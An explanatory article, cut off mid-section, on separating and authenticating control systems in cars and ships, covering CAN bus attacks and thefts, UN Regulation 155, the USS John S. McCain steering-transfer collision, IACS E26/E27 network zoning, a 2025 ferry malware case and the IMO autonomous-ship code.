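Shared keys make this worse because every unit that can check a message can also forge one. If the instrument panel, cruise control and radio all hold the key for the speed message, a hacked radio can send a false speed with a correct code. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes the same problem in two other protocols. MACsec protects Ethernet, which many newer cars use for large amounts of data, and CANsec is a similar protocol being developed for CAN XL, a newer version of CAN.

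*SoK* (2025), a survey of CAN security, adds that the automotive configurations it studied have no way to exclude a compromised unit and give the others new keys. MACsec has further mechanisms for managing keys, but those configurations don't include them.

Public-key signatures would solve the problem, since a receiver could check them without being able to create them. But a common type of signature is 64 bytes long and would fill eight classic CAN messages. A separate key for each receiver would also work, but a speed message with five receivers would need five 24-bit codes, or 120 bits, and the data field holds only 64 bits.

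A designer can still limit the damage by applying least privilege to keys. In a Jeep with SecOC, the second chip would need keys for the radio and heating messages but not for the parking module's steering messages. Without the steering keys, it could not have signed a command to turn the wheel, even after an attacker replaced its program. If the whole bus had shared one key, SecOC would not have hindered the attack. The designer would also have to authenticate diagnostic messages, because an intruder could otherwise use them to silence the parking module.

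### Thefts through the headlight wiring

Car thieves have attacked the bus from outside the car. *The CAN Injection attack* (Tindel, 2023) describes the theft of a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, an automotive security researcher. The thieves overrode the engine immobilizer without the keys and drove away. They had tried and failed a few weeks earlier, and Tabor had posted pictures of the damage.

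In thefts of this kind, the thieves pull back a bumper or other trim to reach the wiring behind a headlight. On some cars this wiring is part of a CAN bus, because the headlight has its own ECU. The thieves connect a small device that imitates the message the key receiver sends when it detects a valid key. The engine's controller can't distinguish the fake message from a real one, so it lets the car start.

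A gateway does not help if it has to forward genuine key messages from the bus that the headlight uses. The maker could put the exterior lights on their own bus and give the gateway no rule for forwarding key messages from it. The maker could also authenticate the key message. SecOC suits this case much better than the Jeep's, because the thieves' device holds no cryptographic key and thieves in a driveway cannot wait 47 hours.

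### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of selling a vehicle. It applies in countries that have adopted it under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approval, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The EU has enforced it for new types of vehicle since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the model did not comply. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so the regulation does not bind a maker that sells only there.

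The regulation requires vehicle makers to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers. A maker must get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. Then, for each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks, reduce them, and show the approval authority that it has done so. It must also provide ways to detect attacks and examine them afterwards, which the Jeep lacked.

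The regulation is less specific about separation. An annex lists threats that closely match the Jeep attack, including unnecessary internet ports left open and attackers who bypass network separation through an unprotected gateway and send arbitrary CAN messages. The listed remedy for both is good practice in design and integration. The regulation also requires makers to secure any dedicated environment for aftermarket software. It does not require separate buses, a gateway with particular rules, or SecOC.

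Under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, engineers list what an attacker might want to reach, trace possible paths to it, rate each risk and decide how to treat it. The standard explicitly does not prescribe any particular technology. It is voluntary, but makers commonly use it to show that they meet Regulation 155, and they write it into contracts with suppliers.

This flexibility makes sense, because a rule written in 2015 might have required CAN gateways in cars that now use Ethernet. But buyers can't learn from the approval how a particular car separates its networks. In 2019 Miller asked makers to disclose which ECUs require signed code and whether a gateway separates the head unit from the steering. Under Regulation 155 the approval authority can ask these questions, but makers don't have to publish the answers.

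### Demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the two researchers, by then at General Motors, gave a conference talk about what had changed since 2015, Miller and Valasek (2025), *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*. Other researchers were still getting into head units and makers' servers, but only one of these four demonstrations reached the steering:

- Subaru, January 2025: Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into a web portal for Subaru employees. They could locate cars, unlock them and start them remotely. They did not reach the steering or brakes.
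- Nissan Leaf, April 2025: the security company PCAutomotive entered a 2020 Leaf's head unit over Bluetooth, crossed to the CAN bus and turned the steering wheel, even while the car was moving.
- Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Škoda, July 2025: the same group found flaws in Bluetooth software that all three used and ran its own code on their head units. It did not show control of driving functions, and Volkswagen said that separate, protected units handled these.
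- Tesla, January 2026: the French company Synacktiv took full control of a Tesla's entertainment system through its USB port at Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking contest in Tokyo. It did not demonstrate control of driving functions.

The Leaf result repeats the Jeep result ten years later, in a car designed before Regulation 155 took effect. The other three results are weaker evidence that separation has improved. Synacktiv won its prize for taking over the entertainment system, so it had no need to go further. Stopping at the head unit leaves the next boundary untested. Volkswagen's assurance came from the company itself.

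## USS John S. McCain, 2017: which console may steer the ship

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48. Steering had moved to another console, and nobody on the bridge realized it. That console was supposed to be able to steer, unlike the component that the researchers first took over to turn the Jeep's wheel.

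The two official accounts are the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, and the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. Both conclude that the steering never failed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters for the news organization ProPublica, add interviews and a confidential Navy report. (This Miller is not the Jeep researcher.)

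### Five stations that could steer

In 2016 the Navy replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, a set of touch-screen stations built by Northrop Grumman. The system was meant to reduce the number of sailors needed, since as few as three people on the bridge could navigate a destroyer with it. One station can control both steering and engine thrust, or two stations can control one each. Normally the helm steers, and the lee helm beside it can take over the engines. Two other stations on the bridge and one at the stern, called aft steering, can also steer.

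The rules for moving steering between stations depend on the mode:

- In the computer-assisted modes, which the written guidance treated as normal, sailors at both stations must act before steering moves.
- In backup manual mode, the system automatically offers steering to every other station. Any of them can accept, and the station that is steering does not have to agree.
- A large red button at the helm and another at aft steering override all other stations. Whoever presses one gets steering at that station.

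In backup manual mode, four stations are always permitted to take steering control from the fifth. This violates least privilege, as did the Smart Ship consoles that could each control a cruiser's whole engineering plant.

### Why the captain chose the backup mode

Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the captain, ordered backup manual mode at 04:36, about 45 minutes before the trouble began. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), he told investigators that the mode gave a "more direct form of communication" between the console and the steering, and that his crew was more comfortable with it. Other captains had told him they sometimes preferred it too, and similarly equipped destroyers commonly used it.

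Miller and colleagues suggest that Sanchez gave the order partly because he had lost faith in the system. It had raised alerts on 63 occasions that August, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed, and another false alarm about a minute before the order. The NTSB, however, noted that Sanchez did not mention the alarms as a factor in his decision. The timing makes ProPublica's explanation plausible, but comfort alone could account for a choice that he and other captains made routinely.

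In either case, he probably did not know that the setting also removed the requirement for two sailors to agree to a transfer. He wanted fewer automated functions between the wheel and the rudder. The two-sailor requirement has nothing to do with how directly the wheel controls the rudder, so the designers could have kept it in both modes.

### From the order to the collision

The times below come mainly from the Navy's timeline.

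1. At 05:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed together. The helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times before. Sanchez ordered a second sailor to take the throttles at the lee helm.
2. At 05:20:39 the lee helm took the steering instead. The rudder, which the helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees to the right against the current, moved to the centre.
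3. At 05:20:47 the lee helm also received the port throttle, which was half of the intended transfer.
4. At about 05:21 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The ship was already turning left, and the Alnic was some 580 yards away.
5. At 05:22:04 the lee helm received the starboard throttle. The transfer had unlinked the two throttles, so moving one no longer moved the other.
6. Seconds later Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft, and the starboard propeller went on driving the ship at nearly full speed for more than a minute.
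7. At 05:23:01 aft steering took control. The helm took it back at 05:23:16, and aft steering took it again at 05:23:27. The crew had matched the throttles three seconds earlier.
8. At 05:23:58 the tanker's bow struck the McCain's port side.

Nobody has established who transferred control of the steering. Miller and colleagues report that the helmsman, the lee helmsman and the petty officer supervising them all denied touching a control that could have transferred it. The system's logs showed no malfunction, so the Navy concluded that somebody had pressed the wrong control. The NTSB thought it was probably a one-sided transfer from the lee helm. Each man's screen showed which station had control, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary type.

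The throttles did more to turn the ship than the centred rudder did. The ship turned about 12 degrees in the minute after 05:21. Between 05:22 and 05:23:24 it turned about 33 degrees, at nearly twice the rate, and for most of that time the starboard propeller was pushing harder than the port one. But a helmsman with working steering could probably have corrected the first turn before the second began.

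### The button that nobody pressed in time

The NTSB found that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing the red button at the helm when the steering seemed to fail, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. Pressing it was the first step in the ship's emergency procedure. Soule explains in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* why the crew skipped it. The helmsman thought the button would send the steering to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety, thought the ship was already in backup manual mode, so she told him to go on to the next step.

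She was wrong because the transfer had also changed the mode. Professional Mariner quotes the NTSB's finding that at 05:20:39 the steering switched from backup manual to computer-assisted control. If the normal rule then applied, the helmsman could no longer take the steering back with an ordinary transfer unless the lee helmsman agreed, and the lee helmsman did not know he had it. The strict rule would therefore have made it harder to undo a mistake that the permissive rule had allowed.

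According to Miller and colleagues, when sailors finally used the red buttons, one at the stern pressed a button and gained control of the steering. A sailor on the bridge then pressed the other button, believing that this would send control to the stern, but it returned control to the bridge. The stern then took control again, the third change in 26 seconds.

### The same mistake under two rules

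Suppose the lee helmsman selects "steering" on his screen when he means to select "thrust". What happens next depends on the rule, as do the later events of that morning and a fire that did not happen:

| Event | Both stations must agree | Any station can take control |
|---|---|---|
| Lee helm requests steering by mistake | The helm is asked to release steering and can refuse | Steering moves at once |
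| Helmsman wants steering back | The lee helm must release it | He can take it at once, if he knows it has moved |
| Fire destroys the bridge | Nobody can release steering to the stern | The stern can steer at once |
| Bridge and stern both want control | One keeps it until it agrees to release it | Each can take it from the other repeatedly |

The two-sided rule would probably have stopped the McCain's first error, because the helmsman was expecting to give up the throttles and a request for the steering would have looked wrong. He might still have approved it out of habit. With invented figures, suppose a sailor selects the wrong function in 1 of 200 transfers, and the other sailor approves a wrong request 1 time in 20. The chance of an unintended transfer is 1 in 200 under the one-sided rule, and under the two-sided rule it is

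$$\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{4{,}000}$$

Even if the helmsman did approve the transfer of steering, he would have pressed a button and seen a message about steering seconds before his wheel stopped working. He would then have had good reason to check the adjacent console first.

This calculation assumes two people make the two decisions. On the McCain, the supervising petty officer leaned over to the helmsman's screen to transfer the first throttle, and the lee helmsman said he had reached across to transfer the second. If one person operates both screens, he is likely to bring the same misunderstanding to both, so the second step adds little protection.

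### Letting a surviving station steer

The Navy had a good reason for the permissive rule. If a missile destroys the bridge and kills the crew there, sailors elsewhere must be able to steer without waiting for approval. Requiring approval could also leave a ship unable to steer in a crowded strait, which is as dangerous as steering from the wrong console.

Merchant ships also need a way to take over steering in an emergency. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a 2023 accident in which the crew of the BBC Africa transferred steering from the side of the bridge to the centre, and the rudder swung hard to port against the pilot's orders. The chief officer pressed the normal transfer button several times without success. After about a minute, the master regained control of the rudder with the emergency override, but it was too late to turn the ship far enough. Investigators concluded that the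 delay in using the emergency procedure contributed to the accident.

But aft steering on the McCain could already use the red button to take control from a destroyed bridge, so the automatic offers in backup manual mode added little in that emergency. They mainly helped the bridge stations that had no button. Giving those stations a button would have served the same purpose, and a sailor trying to move the throttles would be unlikely to press it by accident.

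The offshore supply vessel Jack Edwards had an arrangement close to this, according to the NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C*. To transfer control between its two bridge consoles, a crew member pressed a "general takeover" button twice at the receiving console. In an emergency, one press of a separate button was enough, and a cover protected that button from accidental use. Even the normal transfer needed no action at the console giving up control, so a ship can allow takeover from the receiving console alone and still make accidental takeover difficult.

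An emergency takeover also needs to start from the correct rudder angle. When the lee helm took the steering, the rudder went to the centre. When aft steering took over for the second time, the sailor there had not checked the controls, which were set to 33 degrees left, and the rudder briefly swung towards the tanker. Control engineers avoid this with "bumpless transfer", in which the new station starts with the angle the old one was using and changes it only when somebody moves the wheel. This would have kept the McCain's few degrees of right rudder after the first mistake, and the crew would have had more time to work out what had gone wrong.

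### Design against training, fatigue and oversight

The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It named backup manual mode as a contributing factor. It also said the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, but included this only among its 27 findings, not in its statement of the cause. The Navy's report put even less emphasis on design, and the three causes it lists all concern the crew's actions or lack of knowledge.

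There is plenty of evidence that the crew was poorly trained. The helmsman had enlisted in February 2017 and qualified seven weeks before the collision. The lee helmsman and the supervising petty officer were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different system. According to Soule, none of the sailors had to demonstrate a transfer of steering to qualify. The chief petty officer responsible for their training had received at most an hour of instruction. Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision* reports that Singapore's investigators also thought the crew probably lacked knowledge of the steering controls.

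The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering between bridge stations, and the technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles. Even so, a sailor who knew that the red button brings steering to the station where it is pressed could probably have prevented the collision. After building a replica of the console, ProPublica wondered in *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* whether any amount of training could have been enough, but that doubt goes too far.

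The role of fatigue is harder to judge. The 14 people on watch on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24, and the NTSB judged the lee helmsman among the most affected. Fatigue may explain why nobody noticed the mismatched propeller speeds for over a minute, even though displays showing them were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, but it does not explain the mistaken belief about the red button, which many of the crew shared.

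Destroyers had used the system since 2011 without a major accident, as the Navy could reasonably point out, but the conditions for this one, an unplanned transfer in backup mode close to other ships, may have been rare. The NTSB's statement is fair in putting oversight first, because the Navy bought the design, approved the manuals and set the training, but it gives the design too little weight as a guide to prevention. Training has to succeed with every new helmsman on more than 60 destroyers, whereas a rule in the software applies to all of them, regardless of fatigue.

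The Navy mostly punished the people at the end of this chain, although it also removed five commanders above Sanchez. Prosecutors charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer pleaded guilty to the same offence, partly for failing to understand a system that the Navy's manuals did not fully describe.

### New instructions and physical throttles

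After the collision, the Navy sent instructions to every destroyer, warning that the system's flexibility could lead to an "inadvertent transfer of control". Captains now had to assign steering and speed to different sailors whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered the same division, but his mistake was to do it in heavy traffic and without preparation. In autumn 2018, the Navy also required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

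The NTSB recommended that destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that the Navy follow an industry standard on designing ship controls for the people who use them. The first recommendation restores the two-sided rule only if captains comply, and they had preferred the backup mode despite earlier written guidance. If backup mode also enforced the rule, it would apply whichever mode they chose.

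The Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. Miller and colleagues reported in December 2019 that it would make these changes on new destroyers and refit 32 existing ones over the next seven years, which would finish the work around the end of 2026. That schedule requires between four and five ships a year. When the Navy first installed the system, it completed three or four a year because it had to wait for each ship's long maintenance period. At that pace, 32 ships would take 8 to 11 years. The McCain returned to operations in June 2020, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, which puts the damage at over $223 million.

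Physical throttles make mismatched propeller settings easier to notice and correct, because two levers at different heights are easy to see and one hand can move both, but they do not show who is steering. *Design of computerized system contributed to the death of ten USN sailors* (2019), a blog post, proposes controls that move by themselves to match the current commands, as the throttle levers do in some aircraft under autopilot. If the McCain's wheels had worked this way, the helmsman would have felt his wheel turn to the centre at 05:20:39 as another station took over.

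## Network zones on merchant ships

Each console involved in the McCain collision was authorized to steer the ship. Merchant ships carry many computers that should never affect the steering, such as those for crew email, cargo lists and fuel reports. These computers often share a satellite link with the equipment that engine makers use for remote maintenance. For most ships ordered since July 2024, builders have had to divide the networks into zones, which are groups of systems with the same security needs, so that an intruder in one zone cannot easily reach another.

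### The computers on board

A large merchant ship typically has these networks:

- Machinery: controllers run the main engine, generators, steering gear and pumps, and an alarm system collects their readings.
- Navigation: this includes satellite positioning, the gyrocompass, radar, electronic charts and the autopilot.
- Cargo: a loading computer calculates whether the ship will be stable with a planned load, and other systems monitor tanks or refrigerated containers.
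- Office and crew: these computers handle email, paperwork and private internet use. A ferry adds passenger Wi-Fi and payments.
- Links to shore: satellite and mobile connections serve the crew, the shipping office and the makers who maintain equipment remotely.

Some data must cross between these networks. The autopilot sends rudder commands to the steering gear, and the electronic charts need regular corrections from the internet. The engine sends fuel-use data to the office. A port terminal may email a cargo list, which an officer copies into the loading computer. If the weights in that list are wrong, the computer can show an unstable ship as safe to sail.

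### A heading anyone can send

Older navigation devices exchange short lines of text over serial cables, in a format that the standards NMEA 0183 and IEC 61162-1 define. A gyrocompass that measures a heading of 274 degrees sends this line, after an opening dollar sign:

`HEHDT,274.0,T*2E`

The letters HE stand for a gyrocompass and HDT for true heading. The last two characters are a checksum, which, like the one in a CAN message, guards against noise but not forgery. Nothing in the line proves which device sent it, so an intruder who changes 274 to 284 only has to change the checksum to 21 for the receiver to accept it.

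The designers had good reasons to leave out authentication. Each cable had a single sender, so the socket a line arrived at identified its origin. The cables also usually carried only about 480 characters a second, and a full 128-bit authentication code, written as text, would add 32 characters to a line of 19.

The assumption of one sender per cable fails when an installer feeds several cables into a converter that puts their messages on a shared Ethernet network. Any computer on that network can then send a line that begins with HE. Suppose an intruder replaces the genuine lines and adds 10 degrees to every heading while the autopilot holds a course of 274 degrees. The ship then steers 264 degrees, and at 15 knots it is about 480 metres off its track after six minutes. An officer who compares the track with the satellite position would notice, unless the intruder has falsified the position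 too.

### Ships and equipment under E26 and E27

Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect the ships, and an owner can hardly insure or trade a large ship without their certificate. Their international association, IACS, has two cybersecurity rules that its members apply. Unified Requirement (UR) E26, *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), covers the ship as a whole. UR E27, *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), covers the individual products that suppliers deliver to the shipyard.

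UR E26 and UR E27 are mandatory for ships whose owner and builder signed the construction contract on or after 1 July 2024. According to ABS's *IACS UR E26 and E27*, a notice from the American classification society, earlier versions from 2022 never took effect. E26 covers passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages, as well as mobile offshore drilling units and some other craft. It is only guidance for warships, fishing vessels and smaller cargo ships.

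The systems in scope include propulsion, steering, electrical power, ballast, fire detection, and the navigation and radio equipment required by law. Tierney (2024), a security tester, notes in *IACS UR E26 and E27 guidance* that the rules do not directly cover office IT, but do cover any internet-protocol connection between it and a system in scope.

E26 defines a cyber incident as the result of an offensive act. It excludes ordinary system failures, which another rule, UR E22, covers, so the zero that stopped the Yorktown would not count as an incident. Some of E26's tests would still help against faults. For example, the shipyard must show that the systems survive a flood of traffic from inside their own network, whatever its cause.

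### Drawing the zones

UN Regulation 155 leaves the separation of a car's networks largely to its maker. IACS is more specific about ships:

- Systems that provide required safety functions, such as emergency shutdown, go in their own zones and share no network hardware with other zones.
- Navigation and communication systems may not share a zone with machinery or cargo systems.
- Wireless devices get dedicated zones.
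- Everything outside the rule's scope, such as crew internet, counts as untrusted and must be physically separate, unless it meets the same requirements as the zone it joins.

Other zones may share a switch if its settings keep their traffic apart. This saves cabling, but a broken switch or a mistake in its settings then affects every zone that uses it.

Only traffic that the designer has explicitly allowed may cross a zone boundary, as with the rule table in a car's gateway. The device at the boundary can be a firewall or something much simpler, such as a data diode or a dry contact. A data diode physically carries data in one direction only, so the engine can send fuel-use data to the office network but no message can come back. A dry contact is a switch that another system can sense as open or closed, so it can signal "engine running" but cannot carry a program. These devices suit traffic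 that needs no reply, but remote maintenance needs one, so it has to go through a firewall.

E26 also requires least privilege for human users, and higher privileges should expire where possible. But bridge and engine-room displays that operators need immediately may omit the login if access to the area is controlled. This exception is sensible because an officer avoiding a collision cannot stop to type a password, but it also lets anyone who gets into the area use the display.

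### Losing the network but keeping the engine

IACS requires that the crew be able to cut off any zone, for example by turning off a marked switch or unplugging a cable. The systems in the zone must keep performing their primary function after it is cut off. During commissioning, the shipyard disconnects every network that crosses the zone's boundary and shows a surveyor from the classification society that the equipment still works adequately.

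Having a surveyor disconnect the network cable would have been an informative test on the Yorktown, whose engine controls depended on a shared network. If a cooling pump's controller gets the seawater temperature from the navigation network, for example, it loses that reading when the surveyor pulls the cable. The designer can give the controller its own temperature sensor or a safe default speed, but has to do so before an attack.

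International safety law already requires local controls for important machinery, so that an engineer standing beside the engine can run it if the bridge cannot. E26 requires these controls and their displays to be independent of the main control system. If a network connects the local controls to the main system, they must normally have their own zone. The shipyard tests the local controls with all network cables removed.

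The rule is less clear about what an attacked system should do by itself. One passage calls for a "stable, stopped condition", but the matching test accepts a system that maintains its outputs to essential services while operators take control by other means. Stopping is right for a cargo pump but can be dangerous for the main engine in a narrow channel, so the designer should use the second option there. Similarly, IACS allows intrusion detection software to raise an alarm but not to trigger protective actions that could impair the ship's systems. This prevents a false alarm from blocking a rudder command, but it leaves a real intruder connected until someone responds.

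### Navigation networks under IEC 61162-460

For navigation and radio equipment, a classification society may accept IEC 61162-460 in place of E27's security capabilities. E26 still applies, and the equipment should then have a dedicated zone. IEC 61162-460 builds on IEC 61162-450, which carries the older text-based messages over Ethernet.

IEC 61162-460 distinguishes controlled networks, whose devices and traffic the designer has specified, from uncontrolled ones such as the crew's internet. Three kinds of equipment enforce the distinction:

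- Switches connect the navigation devices. They admit known devices and limit how much traffic each may send.
- Forwarders join the navigation network to other controlled networks and pass only the specified traffic.
- Gateways join it to uncontrolled networks. A gateway has firewalls and a buffer area between them, where a server can receive and check files.

For example, the gateway's outer firewall lets a chart correction from the chart supplier reach the server in the buffer area, and the server scans the file for malware. The chart display then collects the file through the inner firewall. In normal use, a computer on the internet never connects directly to the chart display.

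The traffic limits protect against broken devices as well as intruders. Suppose the gyrocompass sends 50 messages a second of 100 bytes each:

$$50 \times 100 \times 8 = 40{,}000\ \text{bits per second}$$

A fault in a device's network card could fill a 100-megabit-per-second link with traffic, 2,500 times the device's normal rate, and crowd out the radar and position data. If the designer sets the switch to limit the device to twice its normal rate, the switch discards nearly all of the excess traffic.

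### An engine update from shore

Suppose an engine maker has corrected a fault in its fuel-injection software and wants to update a ship with two main engines. On a ship that complies with E26, the update could go as follows:

1. The maker tests the new version, sends the owner a report confirming that it has no unacceptable side effects, and signs the file cryptographically.
2. A technician on shore connects to the ship through an encrypted tunnel and logs in with a password and a code from a second device. The tunnel ends at an update server outside the machinery zone, because E26 forbids exposing the engine controller's network address to the internet.
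3. The chief engineer accepts the session on board. The technician cannot begin before that, and the chief engineer can end the session at any time. The system logs the access.
4. The firewall of the machinery zone lets the update server send files to one maintenance computer, by one protocol, for the next hour. It discards everything else.
5. The maintenance computer passes the file to the engine controller. The controller verifies the maker's signature and refuses the update unless its own sensor shows that the engine has stopped.
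6. The crew tests the engine in port. If it runs badly, they restore the previous version.

For remote maintenance, IACS requires the report, the encrypted connection, the second login factor, the acceptance on board, the log and the ability to restore the old version. A careful designer would add the signature, the one-hour limit and the check that the engine has stopped, which are not on that list.

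The signature matters most if an intruder controls the technician's laptop. The chief engineer is expecting the session and accepts it, since a file name doesn't show whether a program has been altered. The firewall passes the file because it comes from the right server. Only the engine controller can detect the alteration, by checking the signature, just as a signature check on the Jeep's second chip would have detected the researchers' firmware.

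Checking an update's signature does not detect the maker's own bugs, so the crew should update one engine and run it for a voyage before updating the other.

### The ferry Fantastic

In December 2025 French authorities found malware on the Fantastic, an Italian ferry that can carry more than 2,000 passengers, in the Mediterranean port of Sète. Agents of France's domestic intelligence service boarded the ship on 12 December while about 650 travellers waited, according to Talia's *Latvian sailor accused of espionage*, which cites the newspaper Le Parisien. The malware was a remote access trojan, which lets someone elsewhere control the infected computer.

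Arab News' *France probes ‘foreign interference’ after malware found on ferry* reports that the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed the discovery of malware on the ferry. Police detained two crew members, a Latvian and a Bulgarian, and released the Bulgarian. The Latvian faced charges of acting for an unidentified foreign power, according to Associated Press' *France probes 'foreign interference' after remote control malware found on passenger ferry* (2025). Interior Minister Laurent Nunez told French radio that investigators were looking into foreign interference.

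None of the officials quoted in these reports said whether an intruder could have reached the engines, steering or navigation. Italy had warned France that the ship's "operating system" could have been infected. That phrase may mean Windows on an office computer or the systems that operate the ship. Newswav's *France investigates foreign interference after ferry malware discovery* attributes to Nunez the broader claim that the malware could allow remote control of the vessel's operating systems, but gives no technical detail. The prosecutors described a suspected attempt to attack "an automated data-processing system", which could also mean either.

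The ferry's operator, GNV, said that it had found the malware and neutralized it "without consequences", according to The Maritime Executive's *Crewmember Arrested for Planting "Foreign" Malware on Italian Ferry* (2025). That statement does not establish what the malware could have reached, and 3DTested's *French ferry malware arrest exposes fragile boundaries*, a weaker source, reports that GNV did not disclose which systems were affected. The case is good evidence that somebody tried to get remote access to a ferry's computers, but not that anyone could have steered the ferry from shore.

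If a crew member did carry the malware aboard, the firewall on the satellite link would not have kept it out, but zones could still have limited what it could do. A remote access trojan usually has to connect to its operator over the internet, and a machinery zone with no permitted route to the internet would block that connection. Malware programmed in advance can run without a connection, so E26 also requires builders to restrict or physically block ports where somebody could plug in a USB stick.

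### The Coast Guard's rule for existing ships

The Fantastic dates from 1996, so E26 does not bind it. Since January 2021, however, ships in service, including older ones, have been subject to a resolution by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *IACS adopts new requirements on cyber safety* (2022). The resolution calls for owners to include cyber risks in their safety management but does not specify how to divide a network. The IMO's accompanying guidelines, revised in 2024, contain only high-level recommendations, according to ABS's *Maritime Cybersecurity*.

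The US Coast Guard rule *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* took effect on 16 July 2025. It covers US-flagged vessels and port facilities of any age that already need a federal security plan. Their owners must separate information technology, such as office computers, from operational technology, such as engine controls, and must log and monitor every connection between the two. The rule gave owners until July 2027 to submit a cybersecurity plan, though the Coast Guard also asked for comments on giving vessels two to five more years.

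The rule applies to old ships, but it requires only one division between networks, so an owner could comply and still have the autopilot and cargo pumps on the same network. It also does not cover foreign-flagged ships, which carry most of the United States' seaborne trade.

### Old ships and new cables

Merchant ships often serve for 25 years or more, so E26 will spread slowly. If owners replace 4% of the fleet each year and the first ships under the rule enter service in 2026, half the fleet will still be ships from before the rule in 2038. A ship delivered in 2027 may not have to comply if its owner signed the contract before July 2024.

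On the ships it applies to, E26 relies heavily on documents. The shipyard submits a diagram of the zones and a list of permitted traffic, then shows the surveyor that the installed network matches, for instance by scanning for open ports. The owner must present records of how the crew has managed the firewalls, updates and access at the first annual survey, and at later ones only if the surveyor asks. The full test of the zone boundaries is due again when the ship renews its class certificate, normally after five years.

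Suppose that in the second year a technician fits a mobile router to an engine cabinet to avoid flying out for the next repair. If the router connects to the ship's network, the monitoring that E26 requires should detect it as an unauthorized device. If it connects to a serial port on the engine controller, the network monitor cannot detect it. The owner must record such changes, but the people who add an unofficial link are the least likely to report it. A surveyor who opens the cabinet and follows the cables would find the router.

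*Maritime cyber security beyond compliance*, by Viasat, which sells satellite connections, criticizes the rules for a simplistic risk assessment and too little attention to policies and procedures. The complaint about policies and procedures seems overstated, because E26 requires the owner to write procedures for updates, firewalls, remote access, incidents and recovery. Viasat's criticism of the risk assessment is stronger, because E26 requires one only when the owner or shipyard wants to exclude a system from the rules. But fixed requirements also have an advantage, since a shipyard cannot avoid separating navigation from machinery by rating the risk as low.

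### The IMO code for autonomous ships

On an autonomous ship, software or an operator on shore does work that officers on the bridge would otherwise do. The IMO adopted its first safety code for such ships in May 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code covers cargo ships and has applied voluntarily since 1 July 2026. IACS (2026) gives 2032 as the date for a mandatory version, following a roadmap that the IMO revised in December 2024.

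IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets goals and mostly leaves the technical design open. Its chapter on navigation calls for several kinds of separation:

- Autonomous systems for other tasks, such as cargo handling, should not endanger the navigation system.
- If the autonomous navigation system fails, it should be possible to operate the ship safely by other means.
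- The means of overriding that system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system they control.

An override button that is only an icon on the autonomous system's own screen is not independent, because a crash of that system would also disable the button. A switch that disconnects the autonomous computer from the steering gear and connects a separate control would meet the goal. The code uses "should" throughout, and it does not specify whether the two controls may share a network, a power supply or a heading sensor. A faulty shared gyrocompass could give both controls a false heading.

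The code also covers attacks on the shore centre. The ship should have a separate mechanism for cutting off a compromised centre. The ship should then either hand control to another location, which may be on board, or enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested, which might mean holding its position. The mechanism has to work from the ship's side, since an intruder who controls the centre would not activate it from there. But if it acts automatically, an intruder may be able to trigger it with a fake alarm and stop the ship without gaining control of the steering.

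## Driving and entertainment software on one chip

New rules for ships require more separation between networks, but carmakers are moving software from separate ECUs onto shared chips. Lane-keeping software can then run on the same chip as the music player, and a hypervisor has to isolate them, as separate ECUs used to.

### Why carmakers merge ECUs

Many cars run their software on dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), and some use hundreds. *AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano et al., 2025) states that this arrangement can't provide enough computing power for automated driving, and that its wiring takes up space and adds weight and expense. Carmakers are therefore replacing the ECUs with a few larger computers, each serving one function, such as driver assistance, or one area of the car. Qualcomm (2026), which makes chips for these computers, also promises simpler designs, lower costs and a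 shorter time to market.

The Arcfox Alpha T5, a Chinese production car, uses Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8775 chip, also called Ride Flex. According to Gasgoo's *Cockpit-Driving Fusion, Qualcomm Unveils Another Major Move*, the chip supports both the dashboard and driver assistance, including memorized parking and assisted driving on highways and city streets. Gizmodo's *Qualcomm Wants You to Know That Its New Car Chip Has Multitasking* describes a similar combination in a Lincoln Aviator. On a demonstration ride, the car played music, displayed a 3D map and monitored the driver while it held its lane and its distance from the car ahead.

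On the Ride Flex, a hypervisor runs several virtual machines, which are partitions with their own operating systems. The chip also supports a real-time operating system with AUTOSAR, according to a description republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, an industry group.

### What separate boxes provided

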